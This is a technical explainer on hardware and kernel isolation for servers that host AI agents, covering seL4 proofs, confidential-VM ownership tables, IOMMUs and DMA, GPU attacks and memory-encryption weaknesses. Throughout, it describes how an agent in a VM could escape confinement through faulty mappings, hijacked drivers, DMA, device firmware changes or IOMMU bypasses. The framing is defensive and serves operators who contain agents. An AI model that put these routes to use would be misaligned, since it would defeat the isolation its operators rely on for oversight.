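The Linux kernel's security team rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10, while The Hacker News reports a preliminary 5.6 from Red Hat, which treated it only as a denial of service. The lower score is hard to defend because the flaw allowed a successful write to the host kernel's memory, even if few machines were exposed.

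The flaw came from a 2022 security fix. To repair a different bug in nested virtualization, developers made KVM return to the outer VM's settings after a reset, but they missed the page-table pointer. The mistake stayed in Linux for almost four years. KVM now resets its memory-management state on every INIT. The maintainers merged this fix on 2 November, and fixed kernels came out on 17 November, a day before the research became public. Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on 21 November.

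### How seL4 maps a page

To map a page on seL4, a program needs a capability for the frame that holds the data and another for the top-level page table of the address space. It also states the address and the access rights it wants. The kernel then does the following:

1. It checks that the capabilities refer to the right kinds of object, and that the address is aligned to the frame's size and outside the kernel's own range.
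2. It follows the page tables down to the right level. If a table is missing on the way, the call fails and the program has to supply one, whereas Linux would allocate it automatically.
3. It limits the mapping to the rights that the frame capability allows.
4. It writes the entry and notes in the frame capability where the mapping is. If the entry replaces an older one, it also invalidates the TLB.

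Step 3 amounts to an intersection of two sets:

rights in the entry = rights requested ∩ rights in the capability

A supervising program can let an agent read files but not change them by giving the agent's protection domain read-only capabilities for the frames that contain the files. If the agent asks for a writable mapping, it gets a read-only one.

When somebody deletes the capability, the kernel uses the note from step 4 to find the page-table entry to clear. The kernel fills in a VM's second-stage table through the same mechanism, so the VM gets only the frames that its managing program is allowed to map.

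The seL4 Foundation describes this protection of user programs from each other, and of the kernel from user programs, as fully verified. In 2009, the seL4 team proved that kernel objects never overlap, so a page table cannot share memory with a frame that a program can write to. The team also proved that every reference in a kernel object leads to an existing object of the right type, so a page table entry cannot point to a table that the kernel has deleted.

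These rules prevent seL4's own data from containing the kind of dangling pointer that caused CVE-2026-99312. The processor's register could still end up holding one, because the code that loads the pointer into it is part of the low-level code that the proof assumes to be correct. That code is far smaller than KVM's memory management, however, and seL4's developers have reviewed it by hand.

### The kernel's own memory and the TLB

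The proof gives weaker assurance about how the kernel itself uses memory. The kernel runs with address translation switched on, so its reads and writes also go through page tables, some of which it edits. The proof uses a simpler model of the kernel's memory, in which reading an address returns the value the kernel last wrote there. This could fail if, for example, the kernel changed the mapping of its own data between the write and the read.

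The team therefore listed by hand the conditions needed for the simple picture to hold and proved that the kernel meets them, but the proof assistant cannot check whether the list is complete. As the seL4 Foundation puts it, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". A missing condition could leave a flaw in the kernel even though every step of the proof was valid.

The TLB, which the proof leaves out, is a larger gap. Two Linux flaws, CVE-2026-89775 (a missed TLB invalidation) and CVE-2026-68093 (a mistake with TLB tags), were in the kind of code that seL4's proof assumes is correct. seL4 has less of this code, and its proofs cover only one core, which avoids the difficulty of invalidating entries on many cores at once. These differences make an error less likely but don't rule one out.

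According to *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation* (Syeda, 2019), all the major verified kernels made this assumption at the time. They did so because a TLB complicates even the simplest instruction. A read normally leaves memory unchanged, but if the model includes a TLB, a read can add an entry to it and so change the state of the machine. A proof would then have to track the TLB's contents at every step.

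Syeda built a model of the Armv7-A processor's TLB in Isabelle/HOL and then proved that a much simpler model can stand in for it. The simpler model records only a set I of addresses whose cached translations may be out of date. In outline, if the kernel changes the page tables from T to T′, the set grows:

I′ = I ∪ { a : T(a) exists and T′(a) ≠ T(a) }

Removing or changing a mapping adds its addresses to I. Creating a mapping where there was none adds nothing, because this TLB does not store failed lookups. A full invalidation empties I. Any access to an address outside I is safe, and a proof can ignore the TLB for those accesses.

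This makes reasoning about most code simple again. User programs can't edit page tables, so they can't add anything to I and ordinary proof methods work for them. For kernel code, the proof must also show that each address the kernel uses is outside I. Syeda applied the method to context switches and page-table changes in a small kernel modelled on seL4. The model also covers the tags on TLB entries and the separate cache that some Arm processors keep for partly finished translations.

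This answers the objection that a TLB is too complicated to include in a kernel proof, but it doesn't extend seL4's proof. The case study used a simplified kernel on 32-bit Arm, while an operator running agents in Linux VMs would probably choose 64-bit Arm, which also needs a second stage of translation. The seL4 Foundation considers a proof for the real kernel possible in principle, since at least two research groups have verified this sort of low-level code. But it says that combining everything in one framework remains a significant scientific challenge.

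### A second check in hardware

The hardware behind confidential VMs also records who owns each page in a place the hypervisor cannot freely edit, so a bad entry in the hypervisor's page table does not by itself change who owns the page. AMD, Arm and Intel do this in different ways.

AMD's Reverse Map Table (RMP), part of SEV-SNP, has an entry for each page of memory it covers. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes it as a record of who owns each page and what they may do with it. A security co-processor on the chip fills in the table at startup, a step that the Mior attack sabotaged to leave part of the table uninitialised. Afterwards the hypervisor can change entries only through a special instruction, and the guest has to confirm each page before using it as private memory. When the processor has finished walking the page tables,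 it looks up the physical page p in the RMP. If VM v uses guest physical address g for private data, the access succeeds only if:

owner(p) = v, address(p) = g and v has confirmed p

The address matters because a hostile host could otherwise rearrange a VM's pages without taking any away. If the hypervisor changes an entry, the guest's confirmation of that entry is no longer valid, so the guest can notice the change.

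Arm's version, the granule protection table, is coarser. It assigns each block of physical memory, or granule, to a security state rather than to a particular VM. The main states are normal, for the host and ordinary VMs, and realm, for confidential VMs. Firmware called the monitor, which runs at the highest privilege level, writes the table. The processor checks the table after address translation and blocks any access from the wrong state. A second piece of software, the Realm Management Monitor, separates confidential VMs from each other by controlling their stage 2 tables. The processor can cache granule check results in the TLB, so the firmware monitor must invalidate TLB entries when a granule changes state.

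In Intel's TDX, the TDX module, rather than the hypervisor, maintains the second-stage page table for a confidential VM's private memory. The module is software that Intel signs and the processor isolates from the hypervisor. It changes this secure page table at the hypervisor's request, but before adding a page, it checks its own record of who owns the page. On a TLB miss, the processor uses the secure table as it would an ordinary second-stage table. The hypervisor keeps a separate table for memory that the VM shares with it.

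| | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | Reverse Map Table | Granule protection table | Secure page table |
| What it holds | Owner and guest address of each page | Security state of each granule | Private mappings of one VM |
| Who writes it | Security co-processor at startup, then the hypervisor through a special instruction, with the guest's confirmation | Monitor firmware | TDX module, at the hypervisor's request |
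| When the processor uses it | At the end of the page-table walk | After translation | During translation |
| What keeps confidential VMs apart | The table itself | Realm Management Monitor | TDX module |

AMD and Arm both use ownership tables, meaning records of ownership that hardware checks. Intel gets much the same effect by having more trustworthy software manage the page table and check the ownership record. Both Arm and Intel still depend on software to separate one confidential VM from another, but on less software than a full hypervisor contains.

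### One wrong mapping and its consequences

Suppose physical page 700 belongs to VM B, and a faulty hypervisor maps it into VM A. An AI agent controls VM A and finds the page. What it can do depends on the protection beneath the hypervisor's page table:

| Protection | VM A reads page 700 | VM A writes to page 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No further protection | Gets B's data | Changes B's data to values of its choice |
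| Memory encryption only | Gets scrambled data | Scrambles B's data, and B gets no warning |
| AMD ownership table, both VMs confidential | The processor blocks private access; unencrypted access gets ciphertext at most | The processor blocks the access |

With no further protection, the agent can take passwords from B or change its programs, and B has no way to notice.

Memory encryption gives each VM its own key. If VM A reads a page belonging to VM B through A's usual encrypted mapping, the hardware decrypts B's data with A's key and produces noise. However, encryption alone doesn't stop A from overwriting the page. When B later reads what A wrote, the hardware decrypts it with B's key and again produces noise, usually in blocks of 16 bytes. A can't choose the result, but a random value can still do harm, for example if B's software treats zero as "access denied" and anything else as "access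 granted". A could also save the raw ciphertext and put it back later, which would return B's data to an earlier state.

Encryption is even weaker if the hypervisor is hostile rather than just faulty. Vulners' *CVE-2020-12967*, which summarises an AMD security bulletin, says that the older SEV and SEV-ES did not protect nested page tables, so a malicious administrator who had compromised the hypervisor could run code inside a guest. AMD introduced the ownership table with SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging).

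The processor checks the ownership table, finds that page 700 belongs to B, and blocks A from using it as private memory or writing to it as shared, unencrypted memory. The processor doesn't check unencrypted reads against the table, so A may still get B's ciphertext. Ciphertext hiding, an optional SEV-SNP feature, stops even the hypervisor from reading encrypted VM memory, according to The Hacker News.

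The fault might also affect the ownership table, because the hypervisor requests most changes to it. Suppose the hypervisor mistakenly reassigns page 700 to A as well as mapping it into A's memory. A can then confirm the page and use it, but the old contents are still encrypted with B's key, so A reads noise. B's next access fails because B no longer owns the page. B loses the data on the page and may crash, but A cannot read that data or make B accept false data.

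If A is an ordinary VM and B a confidential one, Arm's granule check stops A from reading or writing B's pages. The check doesn't help if both VMs are confidential and the Realm Management Monitor made the mistake, because all their pages are in the same security state. On Intel, an ordinary VM that reads B's private page gets a fixed value instead of ciphertext. It can write to the page, but the hardware marks the affected memory, and when B next reads that memory, the processor raises an error that normally ends B. The attacker can therefore stop B but can't feed it false data.

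All of this protects B only if B is a confidential VM. If B is an ordinary VM, AMD's table lists page 700 as belonging to the host, and the processor allows A's ordinary accesses. The host's own memory has the same weakness. An ownership table would therefore not have kept CVE-2026-99312 from exposing the host kernel but, if the table itself was sound, it would have prevented the attacker from reading or changing the private data of confidential VMs on the same server, even after a complete takeover of the host.

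## Controlling device access to memory with an IOMMU

No processor takes part in DMA, as QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* explains, so the processor's page tables can't restrict it. When a packet arrives, a network card puts a physical address on the memory bus and writes the packet to that address. Hardware designers accept this because DMA is fast. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, calculate that a 1 Gb/s card can receive 81,000 full-sized packets a second, and a processor that had to fetch each one from the card would have little time for anything else.

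The driver, the program that operates the device, chooses the addresses. It keeps a list of buffer addresses in memory, known as a ring buffer, and the device works through the list. Anyone who takes over the driver can put any address in the list, which makes the device a confused deputy.

### How an IOMMU checks an access

An IOMMU sits between the devices and memory. For a card on PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside servers and PCs, it works like this:

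1. Each request carries a 16-bit number that identifies the sender, built from its position on the bus: ID = 256 × bus + 8 × device + function. A card at bus 3, device 0, function 0 has the ID 768. Arm's SMMU uses a similar number, the stream ID.
2. The IOMMU looks up the ID in a table that the kernel or hypervisor keeps in memory. The entry for the device points to a page table.
3. The IOMMU walks this page table much as the processor walks its own, down to the entry for the page that the device wants.
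4. If the entry permits the access, the IOMMU substitutes the physical address and lets the request through. Otherwise it blocks the request and records a fault.

If T_d is the page table for device d, the device can read or write address a only if:

T_d(a) exists and its rights include the requested operation

The IOMMU has its own version of the TLB, the IOTLB, which the kernel must invalidate when it takes a page away from a device. Many IOMMUs also filter interrupts, the signals devices send to make the processor stop and handle an event.

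One physical card can have several IDs. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) describes a server design in which a network card appears as several virtual cards, each with its own driver and IOMMU page table. The IOMMU can tell the virtual cards apart only if the physical card labels every request with the correct ID, so the card's hardware and firmware become part of the trusted computing base. Neutrality, which builds a hypervisor on seL4, acknowledges that seL4 is then "not the (only) root of trust".

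### A network card with 64 buffers

Suppose a machine has 64 GiB of memory, and a driver gives a network card 64 buffers of 2 KiB each to receive packets. The card needs access to only 128 KiB. Without an IOMMU, it can reach all 64 GiB, about 524,000 times as much, including the kernel's code and all page tables.

With an IOMMU, the result depends on where the buffers are, because the IOMMU grants access in whole pages:

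| Layout of the buffers | What the card can reach | Other data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No IOMMU, any layout | 64 GiB | Everything |
| Two buffers fill each 4 KiB page | 32 pages, 128 KiB | None |
| One buffer per page, other data in the rest | 64 pages, 256 KiB | 128 KiB |
| Each buffer straddles two pages it shares with other data | 128 pages, 512 KiB | 384 KiB |
| All buffers inside one 2 MiB page | 2,048 KiB | 1,920 KiB |

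The exposed data may be harmless, but a kernel that allocates buffers from its general heap can easily put its own pointers next to them. The ring buffer needs the same care because, at 16 bytes per entry, it takes up only 1 KiB of its page, and the card can also reach the other 3 KiB.

Even if a page holds only packet buffers, the driver can't revoke the card's access to one buffer while the card is still using another on the same page. A malicious card could then change a packet after software has checked it. The driver can prevent this by giving each buffer its own page and leaving the rest of the page empty, which doubles the memory used, or by copying each packet elsewhere before anything checks it.

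### What seL4 assumes about DMA

seL4's proofs assume that only the processor changes memory. The seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* states this as an assumption that direct memory access (DMA) is off. The kernel has no general way to enforce this, because it has no information about which of a device's registers start a transfer. Anyone who uses a network card has to show separately that the card and its driver write only to the memory allocated to them.

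Under the integrity theorem, each component can make only the changes that its capabilities permit. A network driver has a capability for the card's registers, so it may write to them. If an agent takes over the driver and uses those registers to make the card overwrite the kernel, all of its system calls are legitimate. The theorem is still valid, but it no longer describes what can happen on the machine.

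seL4 does have code to control an IOMMU, both Arm's SMMU and Intel's VT-d, and this lets a system use drivers that nobody trusts. None of the seL4 Foundation's verified configurations includes this code, so an operator has to choose between a verified configuration that depends on trustworthy drivers and an unverified one that confines them. For a machine that runs agents and uses ordinary drivers, the unverified one is probably safer, since thousands of lines of driver code are more likely to contain a usable flaw than the kernel's IOMMU code.

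Developers are adding IOMMU support to seL4 before proving it correct. A 2023 design for Arm's SMMU, in slides published by the seL4 Foundation, uses capabilities to control which device gets which translation tables, and adds a second stage of translation to isolate VMs. Trustworthy Systems (2026), Heiser's research group at UNSW Sydney, added IOMMU support to Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on seL4, in August. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the group was still working on "a clean model for IOMMU support" in September. The March 2026 version of the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* lists four verification projects, none of which covers the IOMMU.

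### Drivers that an agent might take over

An agent can attack a driver through the packets, files or commands it sends to the device. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) describes driver bugs as the leading cause of operating-system compromises and attributes to them most of the 1,057 Linux vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2022.

Smaller drivers help. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group built on seL4, runs each driver in its own protection domain, and the driver's only job is to translate between one card and a standard interface. Its Ethernet driver for the i.MX8 chip has 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver less than 18 months after writing her first program.

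This comparison slightly overstates LionsOS's advantage, because LionsOS moves work out of the driver. A separate component, the virtualiser, shares the card between programs and translates their buffer references into addresses that the card can use. On another board, the LionsOS driver has 397 lines and the Linux driver has 10,678. Adding the LionsOS virtualisers and the component that copies packets to each program brings the LionsOS total to 758 lines, about a fourteenth of the Linux figure.

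The LionsOS network driver handles the addresses of packets but cannot read the packets, because they are not mapped into its address space. This prevents many accidents but protects less against an attacker who controls the driver. The network card needs access to all the packet buffers, so the attacker could make it send one program's data under another program's name, even with an IOMMU. UNSW's *Dynamic IOMMU management in sDDF* points out that fixed IOMMU mappings, which the LionsOS driver framework used at the time, require trust in both the device and its driver. The page proposes a project to map buffers only while the card needs them.

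#### Verifying the driver

The most thorough remedy is to prove that the driver is correct. Zhao and colleagues rewrote the i.MX8 driver in Pancake, a small language with a verified compiler, and used automatic solvers to check it. They showed that the driver accesses only the right registers and memory, writes only values the card's documentation allows, and passes on packet addresses and lengths unchanged. A team member who had never verified a program before did the work in about three person-months. The verified driver uses about 10% more processor time than the C version.

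For DMA, the most important result is that the driver never alters an address, so it can't redirect the card to other memory. But the addresses come from the virtualiser, and the verified driver would pass a wrong one on to the card. The proof also assumes that the card behaves as documented and that an unverified translation tool works correctly. Heiser expects verification of all of LionsOS to finish in 2027.

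Most existing systems use drivers written in C, and their developers can't wait for new ones. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, the company Galois reported that it had verified an existing C driver for an Ethernet device, using a model of the device based on an Intel datasheet. Datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so researchers at UNSW are deriving models from the hardware design instead. That requires an open design, which few commercial network cards have.

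#### Checking or isolating the driver

A small verified program can also be placed between an unverified driver and the device. The seL4 Foundation suggests such a wrapper for register accesses, because on some architectures a write to a read-only register can halt the system. To stop harmful DMA, the wrapper would also have to check the addresses in the ring buffer and deny the driver access to the real ring buffer, so that the driver couldn't change an address after the check. Writing such a wrapper requires detailed knowledge of the device, but only of the parts that deal with addresses.

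For complicated devices, running the existing Linux driver in its own VM behind an IOMMU is usually more realistic. Heiser and colleagues estimate that this takes a few weeks of work for each class of device. Their trimmed-down VMs for disk and sound drivers need 12 and 18 MiB of memory. Heiser argues that such a VM cannot compromise the rest of the system, which holds for memory if the IOMMU works and is configured correctly. A compromised network driver can still drop, alter or copy the traffic that passes through it, so programs have to encrypt anything sensitive before it reaches the driver.

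An agent seldom needs direct access to a physical device. An operator can give the agent's VM a virtual network card and let a separate component handle the physical one. The agent then has to compromise that component before it can attempt DMA.

### How IOMMU protection fails

In 2019, the Thunderclap research project tested how well operating systems used their IOMMUs. Its researchers built a device that behaved like a normal network card but misused its memory access. An attacker would have had to plug it into the victim's computer. Some systems left the IOMMU off, and others left sensitive kernel data on pages that the device could reach. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) cites Thunderclap in a review of attacks on IOMMUs.

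Developers have since closed much of this gap. Linux now treats devices on external ports as untrusted. It copies data into separate pages if the data would otherwise share a page with something else, and it withdraws each device's access immediately after a transfer. But Linux normally trusts the cards built into a server, so these precautions don't apply to them. An agent that altered the firmware of a built-in network card would therefore face weaker checks than an attacker who plugged in a malicious Thunderbolt device.

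#### Before the IOMMU is on

An IOMMU protects memory only after software sets it up. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) describes motherboards whose firmware reported DMA protection as active but had not properly enabled the IOMMU. A malicious PCIe device could read or change memory before the operating system started, and so alter the system that was about to boot.

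Two Riot Games employees found the flaw, which an attacker needed physical access to exploit. It affected some boards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. Six other suppliers, including Intel, AMD and Supermicro, said they were unaffected, and the status of the remaining 14 entries on CERT's list was unknown. The fix is a firmware update, but ASUS also tells its customers to change a setting to "Enable with Full Protection", so the update alone may not protect those boards.

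An agent in a VM can't plug in a card, but it might still benefit from such a gap if it could alter the firmware of a card it had direct access to and the change survived a restart. An operator who reassigns a device after an agent has used it should therefore reinstall or check the device's firmware.

#### Delayed invalidation

When a Linux driver finishes with a buffer, the kernel removes the buffer's mapping from the IOMMU's page table. The IOTLB, which caches these mappings, may still hold the old one, and clearing it after every removal is slow. In "lazy" mode, Linux collects several removals and clears the cache once for all of them. Until then, the device can still reach the old page, even if the kernel has reused it for something else.

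In a 2024 copy of the Linux source hosted by OpenBMC, lazy mode was the default on x86, while Arm and most other architectures defaulted to immediate invalidation. The error behind CVE-2026-89775 also left a guest with access to freed memory, but Linux's developers accept lazy mode's short delay in exchange for speed. An attacker needs control of the device or its driver to exploit the delay, and an operator can remove the delay with a boot option.

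#### Devices that translate their own addresses

Some devices keep their own cache of translations to reduce the load on the IOMMU. They get a translation from the IOMMU once, then use the physical address directly in later requests. According to *IOMMU Support for Virtual-Address Remote DMA in an ARMv8 environment* (2025), AMD's IOMMU checks only whether the kernel has enabled this feature for the device and does not check the address.

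A malicious device with the feature enabled could therefore mark any physical address as already translated and bypass the IOMMU's page tables. Operators can prevent this by leaving the feature off for any device whose hardware and firmware they don't fully trust, though this reduces speed somewhat.

#### Control of the IOMMU by the wrong software

An IOMMU offers no protection against the software that controls it. For example, pKVM, a version of KVM for Arm, is meant to protect VMs from the Linux host, but a host that still controls the IOMMU can use a device such as a graphics processor to access a VM's memory. A series of patches posted on LWN addresses this by giving the hypervisor control of the SMMU, Arm's IOMMU.

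The first version dates from February 2023. In July 2026, Saleh (2026), in *KVM*, submitted the seventh, which would change the status of DMA isolation in the Linux documentation from "unimplemented" to supported on suitable hardware. VMs evidently need this isolation as well as protection from the host's processor accesses.

### Devices for confidential VMs

A confidential VM's devices need to access some of its memory, but the hardware normally blocks all devices from its private pages. The usual solution is a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the VM shares with the host. To send a packet, the VM copies it from private memory into the bounce buffer, and the device reads it from there. When data arrives, the device writes it to the buffer and the VM copies it into private memory.

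The host can read and change everything in the bounce buffer, so the VM has to encrypt its network traffic and disk contents before copying them out, and check whatever comes back. It should copy incoming data into private memory before checking it, because the host could otherwise change the data between the check and its use. The extra copying and encryption matter little for a text-based agent that exchanges a few kilobytes at a time, but they can slow down a device that moves gigabytes.

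Two newer PCIe standards let a device use private memory directly. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the traffic between processor and device and detects changes to it, which protects against someone who taps the connection. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a VM comes to trust a device:

1. A trusted component on the processor's side, such as Intel's TDX module, checks the device's identity, collects measurements of its firmware and sets up the encrypted connection.
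2. The device locks its configuration. If the host changes a protected setting later, the device goes into an error state and loses its access to private memory.
3. The VM examines the measurements and the locked configuration, and decides whether to accept the device.
4. If it accepts, the trusted component lets the device access the VM's private memory through protected IOMMU tables.

Step 3 is a form of attestation that checks the device's firmware. A genuine card with a serious bug in its approved firmware would pass and then have direct access to data that a bounce buffer would have kept from it. The host still needs its own IOMMU rules to stop an agent in the VM from using the device to reach other memory.

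The software for TDISP is unfinished, at least on Arm. In April 2026, Kumar K.V posted a fourth version of *coco/TSM*, a set of 16 patches for the Linux host's support for TDISP on Arm CCA. The patches were still a request for comments, a stage before developers propose code for the main kernel.

### Graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) are the hardest devices to control. They run their users' programs, hold tens of gigabytes of data in their own memory and use their own page tables to keep those programs apart. They also constantly exchange data with a large driver in the host's kernel, and the IOMMU has to permit this exchange for the GPU to work.

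*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that took over a host through memory the IOMMU allowed the GPU to access. The attack began with Rowhammer bit flips in the GPU's own memory. The IOMMU restricted the compromised GPU, which could otherwise have reached all of the host's memory, to the part that Nvidia's driver had assigned to it. The attack still succeeded because the driver did not check sizes and counts that the GPU had written there before using them.

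The IOMMU worked correctly in this attack, but the driver's memory safety failed. The attacker had to be able to run programs on the GPU. The lasting fix is for the driver to treat every value from the GPU as untrusted, while error-correcting memory can make the initial bit flips harder to cause. Running the driver in its own VM, as LionsOS can do, would also have limited the damage, because the attacker would have taken over only that VM's kernel. LionsOS has so far done this with the graphics hardware of a small Arm board, which is far simpler than a data-centre GPU.

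Nvidia's confidential computing mode protects against the opposite danger, a host that spies on work running on the GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six TEE platforms and notes that Nvidia's H100 can extend attested protection into GPU memory. According to the paper, TEEs centred on the processor can use a GPU but can't protect the data in its memory. With the H100, the driver in the confidential VM encrypts data before placing it in a bounce buffer in shared memory, and the GPU decrypts it inside its protected area, so the host sees only ciphertext.

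This works today, but data must be encrypted and copied for every transfer. Forough and colleagues list the overhead of GPU protection for large language models as an open problem. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell GPUs can use direct, encrypted transfers instead, but these also require support from the processor, firmware, hypervisor and guest kernel.

Confidential mode does not make the GPU's driver check the values it receives more carefully. If an attacker corrupted a GPU in this mode, the driver inside the confidential VM could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the host driver in *GPUBreach*. Many agents can avoid the problem because they send their prompts over a network to a model that runs elsewhere and don't need their own GPU. Agents that train models or process video do need one, and their operators would do best to dedicate a whole GPU to a single VM.

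## Memory encryption and what it leaves open

Page tables, ownership tables and IOMMUs control which software and devices can access a piece of memory. They don't protect against someone who pulls a memory module out of the server or reads the signals between the module and the processor, so confidential VMs also encrypt their memory. Encryption works well against a thief who sees the encrypted data only once, but much less well against someone who can observe it repeatedly or alter it. Since 2024, researchers have shown that both are possible with cheap equipment.

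### The path of one write

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how AMD's hardware encrypts a confidential VM's memory. Suppose a program in the VM stores a 16-byte password:

1. The processor puts the password in its cache without encrypting it. Encryption on every cache access would be too slow, and the design treats the processor chip as trusted.
2. When the cache needs the space, it sends the 64-byte line that contains the password to the memory controller, which is on the same chip. A number that identifies the VM travels with it.
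3. The memory controller uses this number to select the VM's key. The chip's security co-processor generated the key, and the host's software cannot read it.
4. An encryption engine in the controller encrypts the line and sends the result to the memory module.
5. If the program needs the password after it has left the cache, the controller fetches the line and decrypts it with the same key.

The engine uses AES, a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. For each block it computes:

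C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is the ciphertext and E is AES encryption with the VM's key. T, the tweak, is a value that the engine derives from the block's physical address. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which combines two values bit by bit and cancels itself out when applied twice. To read the block, the engine reverses the steps, with D as AES decryption:

P = D(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses, so an attacker can't identify matching pages by comparing their ciphertext. An attacker who copies ciphertext to another address also gains little, because the engine decrypts it with the wrong tweak and produces noise.

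But the tweak at any one address never changes. If a program writes P₁ to an address and later writes P₂ to the same address, the memory module receives:

C₁ = E(P₁ ⊕ T) ⊕ T

C₂ = E(P₂ ⊕ T) ⊕ T

When a program writes to the same address twice under the same key, the two ciphertexts match only if the values match, because AES never turns two different inputs into the same output. Equal values always produce equal ciphertexts, so anyone who sees both ciphertexts learns whether the value changed, without knowing the key. For example, an agent's program might always write "approve" or "reject" to the same address before it makes or refuses a payment. An observer who knows that one payment went through can then recognise every later approval by its ciphertext. The observer can't learn a random password this way if the program writes it only once.

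AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but it doesn't stop someone connected to the memory wires. Those wires also carry the addresses, which the processor doesn't encrypt. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues used these addresses to reconstruct which memory a protected program accessed.

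### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Encryption by itself provides confidentiality, meaning that outsiders can't read the data. Integrity and freshness concern what the VM gets back when it reads. Suppose it has written the values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ to address a, in that order:

integrity: read(a) is one of v₁, …, vₙ, or the processor reports an error

freshness: read(a) = vₙ, or the processor reports an error

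An attacker who breaks only freshness can't invent data but can bring back old data. For example, if an operator revokes an agent's permission to make payments, the attacker could reinstate it by restoring genuine data from before the change. seL4's proofs depend on freshness because they assume that memory returns the last value written.

The processor can provide integrity and freshness in two ways. It can block attackers from writing to the memory, which works against attacks from software, or it can use cryptography to detect changes, which also works against someone with access to the hardware. The table compares both kinds of protection in four designs. SGX is an Intel TEE that protects part of a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM. The original version appeared in 2015 and the scalable version, for servers, in 2021.

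| | Original SGX | Scalable SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality against host software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but data patterns leak without ciphertext hiding |
| Integrity against host software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freshness against host software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confidentiality against hardware access | Yes, except for addresses | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once |
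| Integrity against hardware access | Yes | No | Partial, in an optional mode | No |
| Freshness against hardware access | Yes | No | No | No |

These are the guarantees as designed, but flaws can break them. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a malicious hypervisor could use a system setting to make AMD's security co-processor read old data from memory while newer data was still in the processor's cache. The guest's latest changes could then be lost, and the attacker would not need physical access to the hardware.

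In an optional mode, TDX adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Each MAC covers one 64-byte line of memory, and if it doesn't match, the processor raises an error or returns a fixed pattern, according to *TME-Box* (2024). Wilke's *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (2025) gives the MAC's length as 28 bits, so a random forgery succeeds about once in 2²⁸ (268 million) attempts. Wilke adds that this is secure only if something stops the attacker from guessing repeatedly.

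The MAC does not provide freshness because it is stored in the memory module beside the data. If an attacker restores an old line together with its old MAC, the two still match.

### Why large-memory designs gave up the integrity tree

The original SGX prevented replay with counters. The processor increased a counter at every write and used it in the encryption, so the same data looked different each time. The processor needed the current counter value for each read, but there were too many counters to keep on the chip, so Intel stored them in ordinary memory as a tree. *SecScale* (2024) explains that each node holds the counters of the nodes below it and the root stays inside the processor. To restore an old value, an attacker would also have to restore its counter, the node above that, and so on up to the root, which they can't reach.

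The tree takes up more memory and can slow reads as the protected memory grows. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts the limit on protected memory at 128 MB for the original SGX and 512 GB for the scalable version, 4,096 times as much. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that each additional level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so the larger size would need four more levels (8⁴ = 4,096). Each level can add another memory access to a read. Keeping more counters on the chip instead would take 4,096 times the storage. *SecScale* reports that the tree and related records also took up 32 of the 128 MB. At the same rate, they would take up 128 GB on a server with 512 GB.

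Johnson and colleagues at Intel say that customers had started to run whole applications inside enclaves and needed far more memory than the original design allowed. Intel dropped the tree, leaving only a small delay on each memory access. To keep out hostile software, it used a spare bit in the memory's error-correction data to mark each protected line and hide its ciphertext from ordinary software.

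Intel knew that this would not stop hardware attacks. In its paper, first published in 2021, Intel says that there is no integrity or replay protection against them, and warns that confidentiality holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and can't watch the data change. AMD made a similar choice for SEV-SNP, and Wilke says that Arm did the same for CCA.

### Five attacks on memory hardware

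Four of the five attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only observes the signals passing through it, while an active one also interferes with them. The fifth attack, BadRAM, changes the memory module itself.

The costs below cover equipment or parts. The researchers reported the costs for BadRAM, TEE.fail and DDRop, and Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reported those for Battering RAM and WireTap.

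| Attack | What failed | Access to the hardware | Cost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Integrity and attestation on SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module | About $10 | AMD added a check at startup |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Confidentiality and integrity on scalable SGX, attestation on SEV-SNP | Active interposer, DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Outside the threat model; Intel points to an integrity mode on newer processors |
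| WireTap (2025) | Confidentiality on scalable SGX, including attestation keys | Passive interposer, DDR4 | About $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Confidentiality on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and Intel attestation | Passive interposer, DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop (2026) | Freshness on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, and TDX attestation | Active interposer, DDR5 | $159 | Intel and AMD had advance notice |

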